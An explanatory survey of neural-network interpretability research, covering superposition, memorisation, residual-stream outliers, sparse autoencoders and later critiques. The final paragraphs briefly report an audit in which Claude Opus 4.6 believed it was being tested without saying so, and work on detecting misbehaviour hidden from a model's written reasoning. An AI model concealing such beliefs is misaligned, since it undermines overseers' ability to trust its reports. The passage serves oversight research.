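The middle regime worried the team because it might have been a counterexample to the idea that networks store linear features in superposition. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan returned to it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, a collection of preliminary results. They trained networks with a range of learning rates and found that the confusing solutions were failures of optimisation, where training had missed better solutions. They attributed these failures to the low number of dimensions and expected them to be much less common in realistic models.

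Memorizing the training data gave the toy networks the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Beyond that, learning generalizing features gave a lower loss. At 1,000 examples, each example shares a feature with about ten others, so a network can no longer store them all exactly. As the dataset grew past that size, the networks increasingly stored clusters of examples with features in common.

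Given this result, the rule of ten appearances can't mark the point at which generalizing features become the best way to reduce training loss, because each feature appears about 500 times in a dataset of 500,000 examples. More likely, it marks the point at which training, with the original settings, began to find those features. The rule might then change with the learning rate, a possibility that Jermyn's original tests did not rule out.

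The double-descent account also needs revising. The original paper described the peak in test loss as the transition from one strategy to the other. But in two dimensions, the peak occurred at dataset sizes where memorising still gave the lowest training loss, so it can't mark the point where the best strategy changes. The high test losses were real, and the peak in the more reliable four-dimensional networks suggests that poor optimisation wasn't their only cause. The correction reports only training loss, so it doesn't show whether well-trained two-dimensional networks have a peak, or whether that peak would be near 500,000 examples.

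Training can also favour generalisation in networks that have more than enough capacity to memorise their data. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some models generalised immediately even though their estimated capacity was well above the size of the dataset. Larger models memorised first and generalised later. This delay appeared at roughly the model size where memorising became faster than generalising, so capacity alone did not determine which happened first in these experiments.

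### Memorisation in larger models

The toy data leave out much of what makes language hard to study. The examples are random and nearly unrelated, whereas sentences share grammar, facts and phrases. The network also only has to reproduce its input, so the results can't show how a language model stores a passage and continues it from a prompt.

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, a 2025 paper on image generation, describes the closest later parallel, a small ReLU network trained to remove noise from pictures of faces. The columns of the network's weight matrix stored the training images themselves when there were only five, but captured general statistics of the data when there were 10,000.

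The best evidence from language models concerns how much they memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to generalise from, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. On both these strings and real text, double descent began when the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. They mention a theory that a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them, which resembles the toy network's move from examples to clusters. But they measured how much information the models stored, not its geometry, so their result doesn't show that the examples were in superposition.

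The measured capacity depends on the experiment. Song and Ye measured about 0.8 bits per parameter, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found that training makes a large difference, much as it did in the toy networks. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a given number of made-up facts. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew as a power of the number of facts. With more thorough tuning, it grew only logarithmically, up to the largest set tested, 49,920 facts. Storage still takes many parameters, because the model also needs a vector for every name in the facts. Counting those vectors, the larger models stored about 2 bits per parameter.

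In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give some evidence on how models store memorised text. They split the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, into components and ranked them by how sharply the loss responds to changes in them, averaged over many texts. Memorised passages relied more on the low-ranked components. Their explanation is that each passage depends on its own directions in the weights, which matter little on average. This fits the idea of data-point features, but the separation between memorisation and other abilities was far from clean. Removing the low-ranked components suppressed recitation and left logical reasoning largely intact, but it also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts.

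Memorised text may be easier to separate from the rest of a model when it is unusual. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that researchers can remove atypical planted sequences with little harm to a model, but that removing memorised natural text tends to damage its general language ability. The toy examples, which have almost nothing in common with one another, are more like the planted sequences.

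## Tests on trained transformers, and the turn to dictionary learning

The earlier experiments all used synthetic data. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues studied trained language models, because an observation about these models seemed to contradict the team's theory. The matrices connecting each layer to the residual stream could absorb any rotation of it, so the stream's coordinates should be arbitrary. But Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. A large feature with a random direction would not produce such values, because in a stream with 1,280 dimensions it would typically add only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its size to each coordinate.

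### Why a few coordinates stand out

The team reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters. They ran it on about 131,000 tokens and counted the coordinates whose value ever went above 6 or below −6. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates did.

Since the cutoff of 6 is arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which rises when a few values are much larger than the rest. If the coordinates are arbitrary, each feature has a random direction, whose coordinates approximately follow a bell curve. An activity vector is a sum of features, so its coordinates should also follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If just one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 times the typical size, the kurtosis rises to about 74. In the real model, the kurtosis was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

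Elhage and colleagues then looked for what made the coordinates special. One candidate was layer normalization, which rescales the vector before it enters a layer. The standard version also subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. When the team replaced it with a version that does neither, the model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

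Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding as another cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping its largest features in coordinates of their own. To test this, the team randomly rotated the finished model. The loss changed by much less than it varies between training runs that start from different random weights, so the finished model doesn't need its special coordinates.

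Rounding could still matter during training, so the team trained two more models with random rotations built in. One used the same rotation for every layer, so all layers computed in one set of coordinates and communicated in another. The other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the original.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the layers' own coordinates |
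|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 3 | The same coordinates |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

The outliers appeared in whichever coordinates the layers used for computation, and they nearly vanished when the layers did not share coordinates. The team took this as strong evidence against the idea that rounding caused the outliers.

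The strongest remaining candidate was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so it works the same way on any axes. Adam, a common choice for transformers, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so the choice of axes affects what it learns. Suppose the loss falls fastest when two weights move in the direction (3, 1). SGD moves them in that direction, but Adam's first step is in the direction (1, 1). If we describe the same two weights on axes turned by 45 degrees, Adam's first step is in the direction (1, 0) on the original axes.

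Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional because they had reached it by elimination. Some other mechanism could still have been responsible, and they decided not to run the follow-up experiments that might have settled the question.

The direct test is to train the same model with each optimizer. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026), a paper on preparing models for storage at lower precision, cites a comparison with this result and evidence that making Adam less adaptive reduces outliers. It concludes that the directions of strongest activity carry meaning, but their extreme size is mostly a by-product of training.

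Work on other optimizers fits this account, although none of it repeats the test on a large language model. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) found lower kurtosis in image-compression models trained with SOAP than in those trained with Adam. SOAP rotates the weights to match the curvature of the loss before it scales them. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Adam with Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole, for fine-tuning existing models. The differences were small, with Muon giving lower kurtosis on four benchmarks and slightly higher kurtosis on another.

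The architecture matters as well as the optimizer. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that architectural changes reduced kurtosis by up to orders of magnitude in some parts of a model, with no loss of performance. The theory that prompted the puzzle still holds, though. Transformers work equally well without special coordinates in the residual stream, so a researcher can't expect to find the stream's features by reading its coordinates one at a time.

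### Three strategies for finding features

In the toy-model paper, the team had described three strategies for dealing with superposition: train models that don't have it, decode the features of an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. The first seemed the cleanest. The team expected models without superposition to perform worse, but even a poor model with one feature per neuron would have been very useful for research.

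Bricken and colleagues report that this strategy failed for a different reason. They trained models with very sparse activity, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

A model with a single neuron shows why. Suppose every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The neuron either fires or doesn't. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct token probability p.

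If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases. In the rest it divides its prediction equally among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always divides its prediction equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the layer represents no more features than it has neurons.

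Models trained on squared error don't necessarily have this problem, so a decoder that uses squared error may avoid it even if the language model was trained on a different loss.

By May 2023 the team had chosen to decode trained models. In its *Circuits Updates* that month, Anthropic reported that several improvised experiments on real models had been interesting but inconclusive. Some decompositions suggested simple hypotheses about what a model was doing, but the researchers were not persuaded that they had found the model's real components rather than "a convenient lens which might reveal some features while obscuring others". They planned a larger investigation, which they hoped would either find superposition in real models or provide strong evidence against the decoding approach.

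The researchers also had to choose how many features to look for. Too small a dictionary would miss some, and too large a one might split a true feature into several. In the update, they proposed that the right decomposition is the simplest, meaning the one that takes the least information to describe. The decomposition expresses the activity vectors as A = SD, where the rows of D are the directions and S contains the strength of each feature on each input. A larger D takes more information to describe, but it may make S sparser, so that S takes less. The total could therefore be lowest near the true number of features.

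The method worked on synthetic data. The researchers projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions and tried dictionaries of different sizes. When they plotted reconstruction error against total information, the curve turned back at the true number of features. They wrote that a similar turn in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

The test worked poorly on a real transformer. Bricken and colleagues found that total information generally did not track how interpretable or sparse the features were. A decomposition with hundreds of features active at once could score better than a sparser one because it reconstructed the activity more accurately. The team instead relied on reading the features, checking how often they fired, measuring reconstruction error, and experimenting on toy data with known answers.

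### The sparse autoencoder

The method they settled on was a sparse autoencoder, which reverses the toy network of 2022. The toy network squeezed many features into a few dimensions, whereas the autoencoder expands an activity vector x into a longer list of feature strengths f and then rebuilds it:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

x′ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and Wₑ, b and bₑ are also learned. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′ plus a penalty proportional to Σᵢ fᵢ, which pushes most strengths to zero. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty simply by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

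Classical dictionary learning algorithms search harder for a sparse solution than a sparse autoencoder does. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the team worried that a powerful algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder can compute roughly as much as one layer of the model, and it scales to very large datasets. But its training was fragile, and some features stopped firing altogether. The team periodically reset these features to fit inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

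Sharkey and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for superposition in real models before Anthropic did, and they sent the Anthropic team comments on its work. Bricken and colleagues also credit a series of independent reports that followed the toy-model paper and led to a manuscript by Cunningham and colleagues, which appeared shortly before Bricken and colleagues' paper.

### What *Towards Monosemanticity* found

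Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on 8 billion of its activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 features.

One of these features responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the one whose activity best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model predicted Arabic text less well. This is important evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activity, not on its effect on the output. A second transformer, trained from different random weights, had a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's.

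The researchers had picked such features partly because they were easy to check. They also shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, to see whether dictionary learning would find equally sensible features in any network that processes text. In the shuffled model, it found mostly features for single tokens and others that made little sense.

To measure how completely the features described the layer, the researchers replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's loss rose 21% as much as it would have if they had switched the layer off, so the 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. An autoencoder with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

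Bricken and colleagues advised taking these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more features than the last. They also doubted that their features were completely monosemantic, because weak activity was often hard to interpret.

The comparison with a switched-off layer is also generous. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs as well as the one with the autoencoder inserted. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model's residual stream usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. His estimate concerns larger models than the one-layer transformer, but it shows that a high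 percentage can accompany a large drop in performance.

The work also did not establish how many features the layer has. With 512 features, the autoencoder found one for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it found three, one of which responded to base64 that encoded readable text. Larger dictionaries split the feature further. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the true features form tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary represents each cluster with fewer features.

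The toy experiments had included features that tend to be active together, but not features that also have similar effects on the output. An example is a set of features for full stops in different contexts, which all make a capital letter likely. Such features point in similar directions. The team concluded that real models have "both denser and more structured superposition" than their toy networks, and that the basic theory had neglected highly correlated features.

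### How researchers judge dictionary learning now

The most influential negative results came from Google DeepMind in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should help with some practical task. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). They tested the detectors on different datasets and jailbreaks from those used in training. A detector that relies on a few real concepts should handle this change better than one that can use any coincidental pattern in the training data.

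Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the model's activity was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, and one based on about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The features did help the researchers notice misleading differences in formatting between their datasets. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) achieved similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods.

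Smith and colleagues decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not consider the method useless. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team described a wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure.

Sam Marks of Anthropic disputed what the detection experiment had tested, arguing that even a perfect list of a model's features might not produce detectors that generalise better than a linear probe. This is a fair objection to treating the experiment as a test of whether the features are real, but it doesn't explain why the reconstruction lost information. Marks uses sparse autoencoders as a rough way to group a model's activity, and he agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of features have "a big update to make". The team's original safety plan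 depended on such a list.

In late 2026 some researchers questioned whether the neurons had needed decoding at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata withdraws the example that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote. He now thinks the car feature that seemed to be hidden among dog neurons was ordinary generalisation, because no later neuron recovers it from their combined activity. He blames flaws in InceptionV1's architecture for its muddled late layers. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately and estimated that about 90% of these sides had one main function.

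Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also describes neurons as sparse units with concise descriptions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. By this measure, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

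These results weaken the argument from polysemantic neurons, which had motivated the search for hidden features. They have less bearing on the residual stream, because a typical transformer layer has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Even if every neuron represented one concept, the directions in which the neurons write to the stream would have to overlap.

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders. In its *Circuits Updates* of June 2026, it published an extension of the method and called it a valuable tool. But *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the outputs of such tools need interpretation, and introduces an autoencoder that produces text instead of a list of features. One copy of a language model describes an activity vector in words, and another copy reconstructs the vector from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026,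 *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

The team has changed its priorities accordingly. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), its main focus had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to detect misbehaviour from a model's internal activity when its written reasoning doesn't show it.
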